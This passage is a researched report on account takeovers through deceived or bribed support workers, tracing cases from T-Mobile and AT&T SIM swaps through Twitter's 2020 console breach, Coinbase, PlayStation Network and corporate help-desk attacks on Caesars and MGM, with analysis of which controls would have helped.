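Josh Jones, a T-Mobile customer, lost cryptocurrency worth nearly $37 million on 21 February 2020, when a 17-year-old in Canada and an online accomplice took over his phone number. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker got into T-Mobile's systems and used them to make the swap. T-Mobile noticed the swap and reversed it within 16 minutes, but the cryptocurrency had already been stolen.

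Jones took his claim to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. T-Mobile tried to keep the details sealed, but the arbitrator's findings later became public. PhoneArena's *A court document T-Mobile didn't want customers to see* reports, based on those findings, that SIM swappers hit 27,000 T-Mobile customers between 2016 and February 2020 by tricking and bribing employees. The company had a feature that blocked SIM changes, but it offered the feature only to previous victims and did not allow employees to mention it to others who asked. T-Mobile's policy prohibited reusing a SIM that the company had deactivated for fraud, but its internal tools let users undo the deactivation, and the attacker did so.

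T-Mobile argued that it had 53 million customers and only about 100 employees working on fraud prevention. The arbitrator found the theft foreseeable and, according to the Daily Journal's *Greenberg Glusker secures $33M award from T-Mobile in SIM swap* (2025), ruled that the company had broken the Federal Communications Act by failing to protect Jones's private information. But Jones had not done everything he could to protect himself, so T-Mobile had to pay only $26.6 million, half of his damages. Legal fees, interest and costs brought the total to about $33 million, which T-Mobile has paid, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive.

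Michael Terpin's claim against AT&T has taken longer. He reported a first SIM swap to AT&T in 2017. The company gave him a six-digit security code instead of the usual four-digit one and put a prominent fraud warning in his file. In 2018, Ellis Pinsky bribed Jahmil Smith, an employee of an AT&T-authorised shop in Connecticut. Smith bypassed the code check, falsely recorded that he had verified Terpin's identity, and moved Terpin's number to another SIM. Pinsky used the number to reset passwords, found Terpin's digital wallet credentials in the trash folder of his online storage, and stole cryptocurrency that Terpin valued at $24 million.

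The extra code and the warning failed for the same reason: AT&T's system let the worker override them.

Terpin sued for $24 million in damages and up to $216 million in punitive damages. By September 2024 the courts had dismissed everything except a claim under the Federal Communications Act. In July 2025, in *Michael Terpin v. AT&T Mobility, LLC et al* (2025), a judge in the US District Court for the Central District of California ruled that AT&T was not responsible for Smith's own actions, because he had taken a bribe and was serving only himself. But the judge found that a jury could still hold AT&T liable for its own failures, such as not taking reasonable measures to prevent the swap. AT&T had also argued that it was not responsible for the theft because Terpin had stored his credentials carelessly and there were other steps between the swap and the theft. The judge left that question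 to the jury too, and set a trial for 3 March 2026.

The judge contrasted Smith with an AT&T worker in an earlier case who had moved numbers for impostors while trying to do his job, so his actions counted as part of his employment. Under this reasoning, a carrier may be more directly liable when an attacker fools a worker than when an attacker bribes one, even though the customer loses the same money.

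### The FCC's rules

The FCC adopted rules on SIM swaps in November 2023 and cited the Princeton study more than 50 times. Carriers must verify a customer's identity before moving a number and notify the customer immediately when someone requests a move (FCC, Federal Register, 2023). The law firm HWG's *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port-Out Requests* (2023) also lists a procedure for failed checks, an account lock, employee training and record-keeping. The rules cover prepaid customers, whom the carriers had protected poorly in 2019.

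The procedure for failed checks addresses the main flaw the researchers found, at least if carriers use it to stop offering easier questions. The notice seems less useful by itself, because Jones's attackers needed less than 16 minutes, and a warning texted to the victim's number after the swap would go to the thief.

The rules were due to take effect in stages in 2024. On 5 July 2024, three days before one of the deadlines, the FCC granted a request from three industry groups and postponed all the rules. tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) explains that carriers need not comply until the White House budget office has reviewed the record-keeping requirements and the FCC has announced a new date. The postponement did not affect the older FCC rules that Terpin relies on, which already require carriers to take reasonable measures against unauthorised access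 and to authenticate customers properly.

Carriers have also tightened their checks on their own. In November 2026, T-Mobile said that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022 (Keverenge, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*, 2026). The company credits identity checks and optional locks on SIM changes and port-outs, among other measures (EconoTimes, *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*, 2026). A total of 27,000 victims between 2016 and February 2020 is about 6,500 a year. If 2022 was similar, a 99% fall would leave around 65 a year.

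T-Mobile also reported a 99% drop in employee logins stolen through phishing. Attackers had used employee access as well as phone calls. Better login security is less effective against bribery. WCBM's *Fired AT&T Employee's Fraud Scheme Ends in Federal Prison* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a court sentenced a former AT&T store worker in Oregon to 16 months in prison for selling a hacker access to the company's network, which was then used for SIM swaps.

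## 2020 to 2025: Deceived and bribed workers with access to support consoles

A SIM swap gives an attacker one victim's phone number and the accounts that depend on it, and each new victim requires another call or bribe. A support console at a large online service can give access to millions of accounts, so one login to it can replace many separate attacks. By 2020 attackers were tricking workers into giving up their console logins and paying workers to misuse their access.

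### Roblox, May 2020

Roblox, an online game platform popular with children, had more than 100 million monthly users in 2020. That May, an anonymous hacker sent reporters screenshots of the company's support console, according to Vice's *Hacker Bribed ‘Roblox’ Insider to Access User Data*. The console let the hacker look up players' email addresses, change their passwords, remove their two-factor authentication and ban them.

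The hacker claimed to have paid an insider to look up users' data, and then to have targeted a support worker to get into the console directly. With the support worker's login, the hacker no longer depended on what an insider was willing to do and could change accounts as well as view them. The hacker said they had reset the passwords on two accounts and sold the players' virtual items. One screenshot appeared to show a change to an account's two-factor settings.

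Another victim was Linkmon99, a YouTuber known as the "richest" Roblox player. After an earlier hack, Linkmon99 had created a secret email address just for the Roblox account. This was a sensible defence against attackers who find addresses online, as Mat Honan's did, but the support console showed the address to anyone who logged in.

The hacker first described breaking in by phishing a worker, then blamed a flaw in login software. Vice found no sign of one, and Roblox called the attack social engineering. The cause mattered because the hacker had asked for a bug bounty, which companies pay to researchers who report software flaws. Roblox refused and reported the hacker to the firm that handles its bounties. The hacker claimed to have acted only to prove a point, but admitted stealing items once the bounty looked unlikely. The evidence for the bribe is the hacker's word and screenshots of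 an alleged chat with the insider. The console access is better supported, because Linkmon99 confirmed that the secret address was real.

Microsoft had this problem before Roblox did. In 2019 a hacker compromised a Microsoft support account and could read the email of any non-corporate Hotmail, Outlook or MSN user. Vice reported that Microsoft admitted this only after reporters confronted it with evidence.

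### Twitter, July 2020

People who traded in short handles had been boasting about contacts inside Twitter for years. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) cites an analyst who had seen forum posts about "Twitter plugs" and "Twitter reps", meaning cooperative employees, since 2017. Krebs on Security reported that at least two people linked to the July 2020 attack appeared to have run a service reselling access to Twitter employees. However, the New York Department of Financial Services found no evidence that any employee knowingly helped with the attack. The department investigated because the attackers had hijacked the accounts of cryptocurrency companies it regulates.

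The calls began on the afternoon of 14 July. The callers said they were from Twitter's IT help desk and were following up on a problem the employee had reported with the VPN, the software that connected staff at home to the company's network. Twitter had switched to remote working in March, and VPN problems were common, so the story would have matched many employees' experience. The callers captured logins on a fake VPN page and immediately used them on the real one, and some employees approved the resulting prompts on their phones. The prompts came from Twitter's own system and arrived when employees would have expected them, just after entering a password.

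The Twitter attackers posed as support and called employees, whereas in most of the earlier cases an attacker posed as a customer and called support. Support workers usually have some procedure for checking callers, even if it is a poor one. An employee who gets a call from the help desk may have no such procedure and is used to doing what the help desk asks.

The callers also used personal information about the employees to win their trust. This amounts to knowledge-based verification in reverse, because an employee who hears a stranger recite facts about them may conclude that the stranger works for the company. Some employees were suspicious and reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud team. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* notes that the department did not specify what the team did about these reports.

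The first Twitter employee to give up a login could not use the support console. The attackers used that login to read internal websites that explained how to reach other applications, and to find out which employees had the access they wanted. On 15 July they targeted some of those employees, including people who handled sensitive legal requests, according to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) describes the same sequence. Strong protection for console users alone would therefore have left the first step open, because the attackers could still use an employee without console access to find one who had it.

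The leader was Graham Ivan Clark, a 17-year-old from Tampa, Florida, who used the name Kirk on the chat service Discord. A Secret Service agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Szydlik, 2020) reproduces his chat with a broker known as Rolex. Clark said that he worked for Twitter and proved his access by sending a screenshot of Rolex's own account in the console. He then offered the handle @foreign for $500. He changed the account's email address to one that Rolex gave him, and Rolex set a new password through Twitter's ordinary forgotten-password page. Less than 20 minutes passed between Clark's first message about working for Twitter and Rolex's message that he had access.

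Rolex asked to keep @foreign without paying, in return for finding buyers on OGUsers, a forum where people trade usernames. They agreed on a minimum price of $1,000 per account. Clark later told investigators that he and his partners had earned about $40,000 from such sales, according to an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Montgomery, 2021). Joseph O'Connor, a British hacker, agreed to pay $10,000 for one account, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*.

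Shortly before 2 p.m. on 15 July, the attackers used several hijacked short handles to post screenshots of the console. They then took over the accounts of cryptocurrency companies, including Binance and Coinbase, followed by those of Apple, Uber, Joe Biden, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. They used the accounts to promise readers double any bitcoin they sent. The main address received about $117,500 in 415 transfers, averaging roughly $283, and the department put the total stolen at just over $118,000. Cryptocurrency companies blocked more than a million dollars in further payments, the National Law Review reports.

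Twitter counted 130 targeted accounts. The attackers posted from 45 of them, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. To stop the attackers, Twitter temporarily prevented many other users from posting or changing their passwords.

The attackers earned little, given that they could take over almost any account on Twitter. In 2024, a single false post from the SEC's account moved the price of bitcoin, and attackers with Twitter's console could have posted from many such accounts at once. Clark pleaded guilty and got three years in prison, according to The Record's *Teenage Twitter hacker pleads guilty will serve 3 years in prison*. O'Connor's five-year sentence in 2023 also covered a SIM-swap theft and stalking two people.

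### The regulator's findings and Twitter's changes

Two former Twitter employees told Menn and colleagues that more than 1,000 people, including contractors, could use the tools that changed account settings. Twitter declined to comment on the number, but had said that it strictly limited access to people with a valid business reason. Both may be true, since a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many support workers, but each person with access was a possible target.

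The New York State Department of Financial Services found that Twitter had inadequate security monitoring and inadequate control over who could access its systems. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) says the attackers had persuaded four employees to give up their logins. According to ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*, the department also criticised Twitter for going seven months without a chief information security officer and for adding no significant safeguards when its staff began working from home. The department judged Twitter by the rules it applies to financial institutions and called for a new regulator for the largest social media companies.

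Twitter soon hired a security chief, according to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*. The post had been vacant, which may help explain why nobody had fixed the weaknesses, but the attack worked because employees could enter their logins on a fake page and so many of those logins opened the console. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told investors that the company had fallen behind on protecting employees from social engineering and restricting its internal tools.

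Immediately after the attack, Twitter sharply reduced access to those tools and warned users that support would be slower. Employees had to change their passwords in front of their managers, according to Engadget's *Twitter's changes since the June attack include requiring security keys*. In September 2020 Twitter announced longer-term changes:

- stricter checks on team members with access, who had to give a specific justification for viewing customer data;
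- better detection of suspicious logins and other unusual activity in its internal systems;
- two new compulsory training sessions for people who could see non-public information;
- phishing-resistant security keys for employees.

The security keys probably did the most to prevent a repeat. Like a passkey, a security key works only with the genuine web address, so an employee fooled by the caller would still have had nothing useful to type into the fake page. Twitter later made keys compulsory for every employee account in less than three months and sent keys to more than 5,500 workers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Training is a weaker defence because it has to work on everyone the attackers call. In July 2020 some employees recognised the calls as suspicious, but the attackers succeeded with others.

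### Meta's "Oops" channel

Meta had an internal account recovery channel called Oops, short for Online Operations. It dated from Facebook's early years, according to Dawn, and let employees help people they knew who had forgotten a password or lost an account to a hacker. In November 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that some workers had been selling this help.

Over the previous year, Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors whom it accused of improperly taking over accounts. Some had allegedly accepted thousands of dollars from hackers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's summary of the Journal's findings, *WSJ report* (2022). Several were security guards at Meta's offices. Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'* reports that they worked for a contractor, Allied Universal, and got access to Oops as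 part of their onboarding. Guards don't handle customers' account problems, so their access made Oops easier to abuse without improving customer support.

Oops relied on the employee's word that they knew the account's owner. Meta accused one former Allied contractor of helping outsiders take over Instagram accounts, even after he had left, and another of taking thousands of dollars in bitcoin for resets. Both denied wrongdoing and said they had each requested about 20 resets, for friends, family or people they trusted. The second also said that a stranger had asked her for more resets and harassed her when she refused. Oops was meant for uses such as helping friends, and in a log of requests, twenty resets for friends might look much the same as twenty for paying clients.

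Some of the paying clients may have been the accounts' real owners. Locked-out users often could not get back in by contacting Facebook, so some looked for outsiders with contacts at Meta, according to Panorama.am's *Meta reportedly fired employees for hijacking user accounts* (2022). Paying for account recovery broke Meta's rules even for a real owner. A thief could pay for the same service, and a middleman had little reason to tell the worker whether the client was the owner or a thief.

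Allied told its staff not to use Oops, and Fox Business reports that Meta told its own employees to stop using it too.

### Coinbase's overseas support workers

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support workers. The workers supplied customer data but did not transfer accounts. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals did not get passwords, customer funds or private keys (the secret codes that control cryptocurrency).

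They did get names, addresses, phone numbers, partial bank account numbers, images of identity documents and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025). The Block's *Coinbase estimates $180M to $400M in costs tied to customer data breach* (2025) reports that the theft may have affected up to 1% of the customers who transacted in a given month.

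The criminals wanted the data to deceive customers directly. A caller who knows someone's address and part of their bank account number can sound like a genuine Coinbase support worker, much as Twitter's attackers used personal details to sound like the IT help desk. The criminals tricked some customers into sending them money. A second factor gives little protection here, because the person logging in and making the payment is the account's real owner.

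The stolen data could also help attackers pass identity checks at other companies. AT&T and PayPal had accepted the last four digits of a Social Security number as proof of identity, and PayPal had asked Brian Krebs for a copy of his driving licence to restore his account. Even if Coinbase changes its own checks, it cannot make other companies stop accepting these details.

The criminals demanded $20 million, apparently to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It promised to reimburse customers who had sent the criminals money, and estimated its total costs at $180 million to $400 million. White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, cites reports that the support workers earned less than $5,000 a year. The ransom demand equaled more than 4,000 years of such pay, so the criminals could afford to offer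 a worker several years' wages.

Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* told customers that the company's own monitoring had detected the improper access. But White notes that outside researchers had been warning for months about scammers who seemed to have private Coinbase data. In February one of them, zachxbt, wrote that users were losing tens of millions of dollars every month. The monitoring came too late to protect any victims whose data came from the bribed workers, though some of the scammers may have had other sources.

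### Controls against stolen logins and bribes

Better caller verification does not stop an attacker who steals a support worker's login or bribes the worker. Even perfect verification questions for Twitter's customers would not have stopped Clark, because he would not have had to answer them.

Security keys would have defeated Clark's fake page, but they would not have prevented the bribery at Coinbase, because the bribed workers had legitimate access to customer data and would have had keys of their own.

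Reducing the number of people with access helps against both stolen logins and bribes. Suppose one worker in 500 would accept a bribe in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 workers can use the console, the chance that at least one would accept is

1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

With 100 workers, it falls to about 18%. The bribery rate is invented, but the comparison shows why giving security guards access to Oops was a mistake. Twitter had already restricted access to the accounts of national leaders after a rogue employee briefly deleted Donald Trump's account. Menn and colleagues suggest this could explain why the attackers hijacked Biden's account but not Trump's.

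A company can also require a second worker to approve sensitive changes. Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, recommended this after the Twitter attack, and John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, proposed it for every account with more than 10,000 followers. Under this rule, one bribed worker could not hand over an account alone. But Twitter's attackers had four employees' logins. At least one did not open the console, but the attackers might still have used one login to make a request and another to approve it. The rule is stronger if the system chooses the approver at random, because attackers would then need to control a large share of the workers.

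Approval rules for account changes don't stop workers from leaking data they can read. The Roblox insider and Coinbase's workers could leak customer details without changing anything, and looking up customers is a normal part of support work. A company can hide details that workers don't need, such as images of identity documents, or let them open an account's record only when its owner has asked for help. Twitter's requirement for a specific justification is a weaker control because a dishonest worker can invent one.

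Logs help investigators afterwards, but they prevent harm only if someone reviews them or an alarm goes off in time. After the Roblox attack, Matt Radolec of Varonis, which sells software for detecting insider threats, advised employers in SC Media's *Roblox hacker enabled by insider threats* to watch for workers who open unusually large amounts of data. That could catch someone copying thousands of customer records, but it is less likely to catch a worker who sells one reset a week, unless the company also checks whether the account's owner requested it.

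## 2022 to 2026: Game accounts handed over by customer support at EA and PlayStation

The attackers who targeted customers of the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA) and of PlayStation Network (PSN), Sony's online service, after the 2020 Roblox hack seem mostly to have contacted customer support and posed as the account's owner. This method is older than the Roblox hacker's, which was to change players' accounts with a support worker's login.

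### What a game account is worth

Some accounts hold things a thief can sell immediately. In FIFA Ultimate Team, a mode of EA's football games, people build squads by trading digital footballers for in-game coins, and a thief can move the footballers and coins to another account. People also sell short PlayStation usernames, as they did short Twitter usernames. Parreno (2026), in *Fans Demands Sony Investigate PSN Accounts Being Sold In Black Market*, quotes the X account PSNINSIDE, which says it has evidence of thousands of PSN accounts and usernames on sale through Telegram, Instagram and other marketplaces. Some of the usernames have only three or four characters.

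PlayStation also awards trophies for completing challenges, including a platinum trophy for earning all the others in a game. A large collection takes years to build and stays with the account, so anyone who wants to buy one has to buy the account. In 2025 the account of dav1d_123, then the top-ranked trophy hunter, appeared for sale on Telegram, according to PlayStation LifeStyle's *PSA*.

Purchased games add to an account's value. Barker (2026) notes in *Yet More PS5 Security Concerns as Another High-Profile Account Is Hacked* that a PSN account can hold thousands of dollars' worth of purchases. Gańko (2026), in *Polski gracz stracił dostęp do profilu PSN z 250 grami*, describes a Polish player who had 250 games and almost 100 platinum trophies, and had spent more than 17,000 zloty. Sony suspended the account after a hacker took it over.

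Support desks for such services also get many honest requests, because some players opened their accounts many years ago with an email address they no longer use, and few of them will have kept backup codes. Tech4Gamers' *Critical PlayStation Security Vulnerability Makes It Incredibly Easy To Hack Accounts* puts PSN's monthly users at more than 120 million, and V (2026) reports in *PlayStation player base and monthly active users reached record high in September* that the number has since reached a new high. If one user in 1,000 asked for help getting back in each month, a proportion invented for illustration, Sony would get about 4,000 requests a day.

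### EA's support workers and the manager-approval rule

Around the start of 2022, attackers took over the accounts of several well-known streamers and Ultimate Team traders and took all the coins and footballers in them. Video Games Chronicle's *EA apologises for FIFA account takeovers and says it’s improving security* (2022) relays claims that the attackers gave EA's live-chat workers only the victim's Xbox or PlayStation username, and kept trying until a worker revealed or changed the account's email address or reset the password. Live chat suits repeated attempts because starting a new conversation takes almost no effort and workers can't recognise a voice.

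EA confirmed the takeovers on 11 January. In a statement to players, *FIFA 22* (2022), it said the attackers had used threats and other social engineering to exploit "human error" among its support workers and bypass two-factor authentication. EA estimated that they had taken over fewer than 50 accounts this way, but it was still investigating other claims.

EA did not describe the threats. A threatened worker may give in even if they suspect that the person in the chat is an impostor, so better identity questions would not necessarily help.

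EA said it would retrain everyone who helped customers with their accounts, with particular attention to the techniques used in these attacks, and require a manager to approve every change of email address. It would also update its support software to flag suspicious activity and at-risk accounts, and to leave less room for mistakes. EA warned that customers might have to wait longer.

The approval rule probably did the most against threats, since a worker who cannot change the address alone has less to give an attacker. It also helps against repeated attempts. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 20% chance per call had an 89% chance of at least one success in ten calls. If a manager independently approved only 20% of the bad requests that got past a worker, the chance per attempt would fall to 4%, and over ten attempts to

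1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰ ≈ 34%

That is still high, and it assumes that managers check each request. If a manager approves everything to clear a queue, the chance stays at 89%. Managers also rely on what the worker tells them, so if an impostor has answered every question correctly, the manager has little more reason to refuse than the worker had.

### Nicolas Lellouche's account

In December 2025, someone changed the email address and password on the PSN account of Nicolas Lellouche, a technology journalist at the French site Numerama. The account had a strong password, two-factor authentication and a passkey, according to Gfinity Esports' *PSN Security Flaw Could Put Millions of PlayStation Accounts at Risk*. Tech4Gamers reports that the attacker changed the passkey too. The attacker also changed Lellouche's username, and he was charged €9.99 for it.

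Insider Gaming's *PlayStation Network Hacking Incident Reveals Major Security Flaw* reports that when Lellouche phoned PlayStation support, he had to give only his username and the transaction number from an old invoice, and that the invoice could be from any year. He got the account back, but the attacker took it again within an hour. Lellouche's post on X, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *PlayStation Security Shock*, describes two takeovers in 20 minutes.

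This time Lellouche could not reach support by phone, so he messaged his old PSN account from a new one. The attacker replied that they had used a transaction number he had posted online. The number was visible in a screenshot he published in 2023.

When Lellouche reached support again and explained what had happened, the worker asked for his date of birth, original email address and original username. The account was apparently suspended, and support told him to expect an answer in five to ten days. On 24 December he wrote that Sony had restored his original email address overnight but had not contacted him.

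Part of this account relies on the attacker's own claims. The attacker told Lellouche that they had "coded an app" to reach Sony's servers, and promised a video of it that had not arrived when Insider Gaming published its article. De Meo, in *‘It’s A Fatal Security Flaw With Sony’s Security Systems’*, summarises an earlier post, which Lellouche later deleted, that said the attacker seemed to be using internal tools and needed only an email address. The transaction number is a more believable explanation and would not have required an app. Lellouche had published one, and support had accepted the same kind of proof from him. Sony could presumably check its support records to see which explanation is right, but it has not published any findings.

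### The same proof from the owner and the thief

If the attacker's explanation is true, Lellouche and the thief passed the same check by naming the account and supplying a genuine transaction number, and support gave each of them control.

It makes no difference how careful the worker is. Suppose a worker follows the procedure perfectly, accepting every caller with the right answers and rejecting everyone else. How far a correct answer should change the worker's mind depends on how much likelier an owner is to give it than a thief:

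odds of owner after the check = odds before × P(pass | owner) / P(pass | thief)

Lellouche had the number on an invoice, and the thief had it from the screenshot. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so the call does not change the odds that the caller is the account's owner.

The check works better than this for most PSN accounts, because a stranger doesn't know the owner's transaction numbers. But attackers don't pick accounts at random. The deleted post said that hackers collect screenshots to take over the accounts shown in them. That claim also seems to come from the attacker, but the method would make sense. If hackers do choose accounts this way, the check can fail on nearly every account they attack.

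More training in the procedure might have helped at AT&T in 2012, where a worker ignored a failed security question, but it would not have helped here. Under EA's rule, a manager would have been asked to approve a request that came with correct answers.

After the first takeover, Lellouche could change his password but not the details of a purchase he had made years before, and he said the flaw could be exploited "infinitely" until Sony fixed it. Refusing that one purchase's number might not have been enough, because an intruder could presumably have looked up the account's other purchases. PlayStation LifeStyle reports that Sony's support also accepted the last digits of a payment card or the serial number of a console. In 2012, Apple had at least required a billing address along with the card digits.

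Support replaced the email address on the account without asking for the passkey, so nobody had to forge its signature. This report began with an imaginary phone line that let someone get around a passkey, and the same thing happened at Sony.

The one warning sign was the series of three consecutive requests about the same account, which De Meo points out raised no suspicion. A worker who saw all three could not have told which caller was the owner, but could have told that the callers were probably not all the same person. The right response is then to stop making changes until someone has investigated, as Sony eventually did. A support console could apply such a freeze automatically, which would lock out both the thief and the real owner for some days.

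The questions in Lellouche's later call were better, since a recent thief is less likely to know an account's original username. But this was still knowledge-based verification, and a journalist's date of birth may not be hard to find.

### The takeovers of 2026

About six months later, someone took Lellouche's account again. De Meo (2026), in *Critical PlayStation Network Security Issue Still Hasn't Been Addressed*, reports that Sony's only known precaution had been to mark the account as high-risk, with an instruction that customer service must not intervene. It is unclear how the intruder got past this. If the mark was only a note for workers to read, it had the same weakness as the warnings Amazon put on Eric Springer's account and AT&T put in Michael Terpin's file. A setting that disabled the worker's reset button would have been safer.

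Reports disagree about whether the original hacker returned. De Meo thinks it was a different person, because the new intruder left the username alone and played other games. PlayStation LifeStyle's *PlayStation Account Hacking Problem Getting Worse, Sony Silent* (2026) says the original hacker kept coming back with the same transaction number. Neither account has much evidence behind it, and the original hacker could have changed habits.

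In May 2026 an attacker took over the account of Colin Moriarty, who hosts a PlayStation podcast. Another victim had warned him two days earlier that he would be next, according to Notebookcheck's *PlayStation account hacks targeting media personalities shine light on major security vulnerability*. His co-host then received a message from the stolen account saying "you're next". PlayStation support seemed unaware of any wave of attacks. It removed Moriarty's credit card from the account but told him that a solution would take three weeks. He got the account back sooner through people he knew at Sony.

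PlayStation LifeStyle reports that Moriarty had not posted transaction numbers or screenshots, so avoiding such posts was not a complete defence. MP1st's *PlayStation Accounts Reportedly Easy to Hack Due to Major System Flaw* says that support reportedly asked for a username and one detail of a purchase, while Barker's list adds the account's email address. Barker writes that outsiders can find or infer some of these details, but these accounts do not establish which ones Moriarty's attacker used.

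The reports continued in the autumn. On 3 October RealRadec, a PlayStation fan with more than 30,000 followers on X, wrote that he had changed his password several times, signed out of all devices and switched two-factor authentication back on, but the attacker had still changed his email address. That would fit an attacker going through support, who wouldn't need the password, but he did not say in the post how the attacker got in.

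He soon recovered the account and admitted that "not many have my reach" (Barker, 2026, *'This Needs to Change'*). Most cases that reach the press involve people with an audience, who are also the most likely to get help. After Lellouche's first report, other players told him that victims sometimes lost their accounts for good. Meta's Oops channel was unfair in the same way, since it worked best for people who knew an employee.

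### Bribery allegations

PSNINSIDE also says that some sellers of stolen accounts claim to have access to, or help from, people inside PlayStation customer support. Cadot (2026), in *Des employés du support PlayStation revendraient vos comptes à des hackers*, writes that nothing has been proved, but the theory fits what happened to Numerama's journalist. Like the people who traded Twitter handles, sellers have a reason to boast about insiders.

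Sources gave Moriarty another explanation. They alleged that Sony used low-cost support workers in various countries and did not properly enforce some security procedures, according to Twentytwo13's *How is PlayStation Network security handled since the worldwide breach in 2011?* (2026).

Neither bribery nor ignored rules are needed to explain Lellouche's first two takeovers, because he had got through support's checks himself by giving a username and a transaction number, without bribing anyone. They would better explain how someone got past the mark on his account in 2026, if the mark was as clear as De Meo reports.

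### How the two companies responded

EA took a few weeks to say how the attackers got in, roughly how many accounts they took and what it would change. Amazon and Apple took only days in 2012. According to Notebookcheck, Sony had still said nothing publicly by 19 May 2026, almost five months after Lellouche's first report.

On an earnings call on 5 November 2026, Sony's chief financial officer, Lin Tao, apologised for "a series of incidents". She said that the company took them seriously but could not give details, and that cyberattacks were becoming "more complex and sophisticated". Giving support staff a number from an old screenshot is neither complex nor sophisticated, but she may have had other attacks in mind. In October, players had reported strangers adding themselves to PSN accounts as child family members, and Sony was reportedly investigating (GamesRadar+, *Sony reportedly investigating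 as PS5 users report hackers posing as children*). That problem appears to be separate and not to involve support staff.

Sony may have tightened its checks without announcing it, and a company has some reason not to tell attackers which questions its workers ask. But EA announced its approval rule without revealing any questions. EA's problem was also easier in one respect, because it said its workers had made mistakes, and it could supervise them more closely. Sony would have to stop accepting proof that its procedure apparently treated as valid, and find another way to verify the many honest players whose only proof is an old receipt.

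## 2023 to 2026: Calls to corporate IT help desks

When PlayStation support gave an impostor control of Nicolas Lellouche's account, the damage stopped at that account. The same mistake by a corporate IT help desk can do far more harm, because the help desk resets employees' logins, and one of those logins may open the email system, the order book or the controls for hotel door locks. In August and September 2023, attackers got into three large American companies by deceiving their IT support: the bleach maker Clorox and the casino operators Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts. The callers in this section mostly posed as employees who needed help, whereas Twitter's attackers in 2020 called employees and posed as the help desk.

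### Single sign-on

Employees of a large company may use dozens of applications, so many companies use single sign-on instead of a separate password for each one. An employee logs in once to a central service called an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra. When the employee opens an application, the identity provider sends it a signed message confirming who the employee is, and the application accepts that message in place of a password.

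A central login improves security because the company can require a passkey for every application at once and, when someone leaves, close one account instead of forty. But if a help desk worker resets an employee's central login for an impostor, that one call gives the impostor access to everything the employee is allowed to open.

The worst case is the takeover of an account that controls the identity provider. Okta's most powerful role, Super Administrator, lets its holder give other accounts more privileges and reset other administrators' second factors. Suppose ten people at a company hold this role and all log in with passkeys. If the help desk can reset any of their passkeys after asking for a name and a manager's name, all of the company's applications are only as secure as that phone check. The attacker needs to impersonate only one of the ten successfully, and can choose which one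 to try.

### Okta's warning

Around the end of August 2023, Okta warned its customers in *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) about a series of calls that several American customers had reported in recent weeks. The callers were trying to persuade service desk workers to reset every second factor on the accounts of highly privileged users.

The callers seemed to have the users' passwords already, or another way around the password check. That left the second factor, which they asked the help desk to remove. To the worker, the request looked the same as one from an employee who had replaced a phone.

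With a Super Administrator's account, the attackers gave other accounts more privileges and reset other administrators' second factors. In some cases they removed the requirement for a second factor. They also connected their own identity provider to the victim's, which let them log in to applications as other employees. Companies use this feature legitimately after mergers, when the staff of one business need the applications of another. Once attackers have done this, returning the first account to its owner is no longer enough to end their access.

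Okta recommended phishing-resistant logins, visual checks of callers, alerts whenever someone resets all of a user's factors, and approval by two people before anyone receives a more powerful role. On 9 September it also recommended setting up help desk roles so that they exclude highly privileged administrators.

That late addition is probably the best protection against these calls. A company can create a custom help desk role and limit whose accounts it covers, so that a worker cannot reset an administrator's login even if they believe the caller. Administrators who lose their phones need another way back in, but a company has few administrators, and they can go to a colleague who knows them. That would not be practical for 10,000 ordinary employees.

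### Caesars

Okta's warning came too late for Caesars. An intruder got into the company's network on 18 August 2023 and began copying data around 23 August, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2023). Caesars told Maryland's attorney general in its *Notice of Data Security Incident* that it had noticed suspicious activity on 19 August. The copying began about four days after that, so the company's first countermeasures presumably missed some of the intruder's access.

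Caesars Entertainment's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors, attributes the intrusion to "a social engineering attack on an outsourced IT support vendor". Caesars did not name the vendor or describe a phone call. The attack may have been one of the calls Okta described, since the timing and target fit.

The intruder copied Caesars' loyalty programme database, which held driving licence numbers, Social Security numbers or both for a significant number of members. The hotels, casinos and gaming apps kept running. Caesars said it had taken steps to ensure that the intruder deleted the data, "although we cannot guarantee this result". The notice does not mention a ransom, but SiliconANGLE (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the hackers demanded $30 million and Caesars paid about half.

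If that report is right, Caesars paid criminals around $15 million for a promise, which it could not verify, that they would keep no copy of the data. A copy could help someone impersonate the programme's members to other companies' support desks.

### MGM Resorts

MGM had about a week to act on Okta's warning. The attackers said they had been inside its network since Friday 8 September 2023, and by Sunday 10 September the company was in serious trouble. MGM had 36,000 hotel rooms, and its chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, later said that the telephones, casino system, hotel system and room keys did not work for four or five days.

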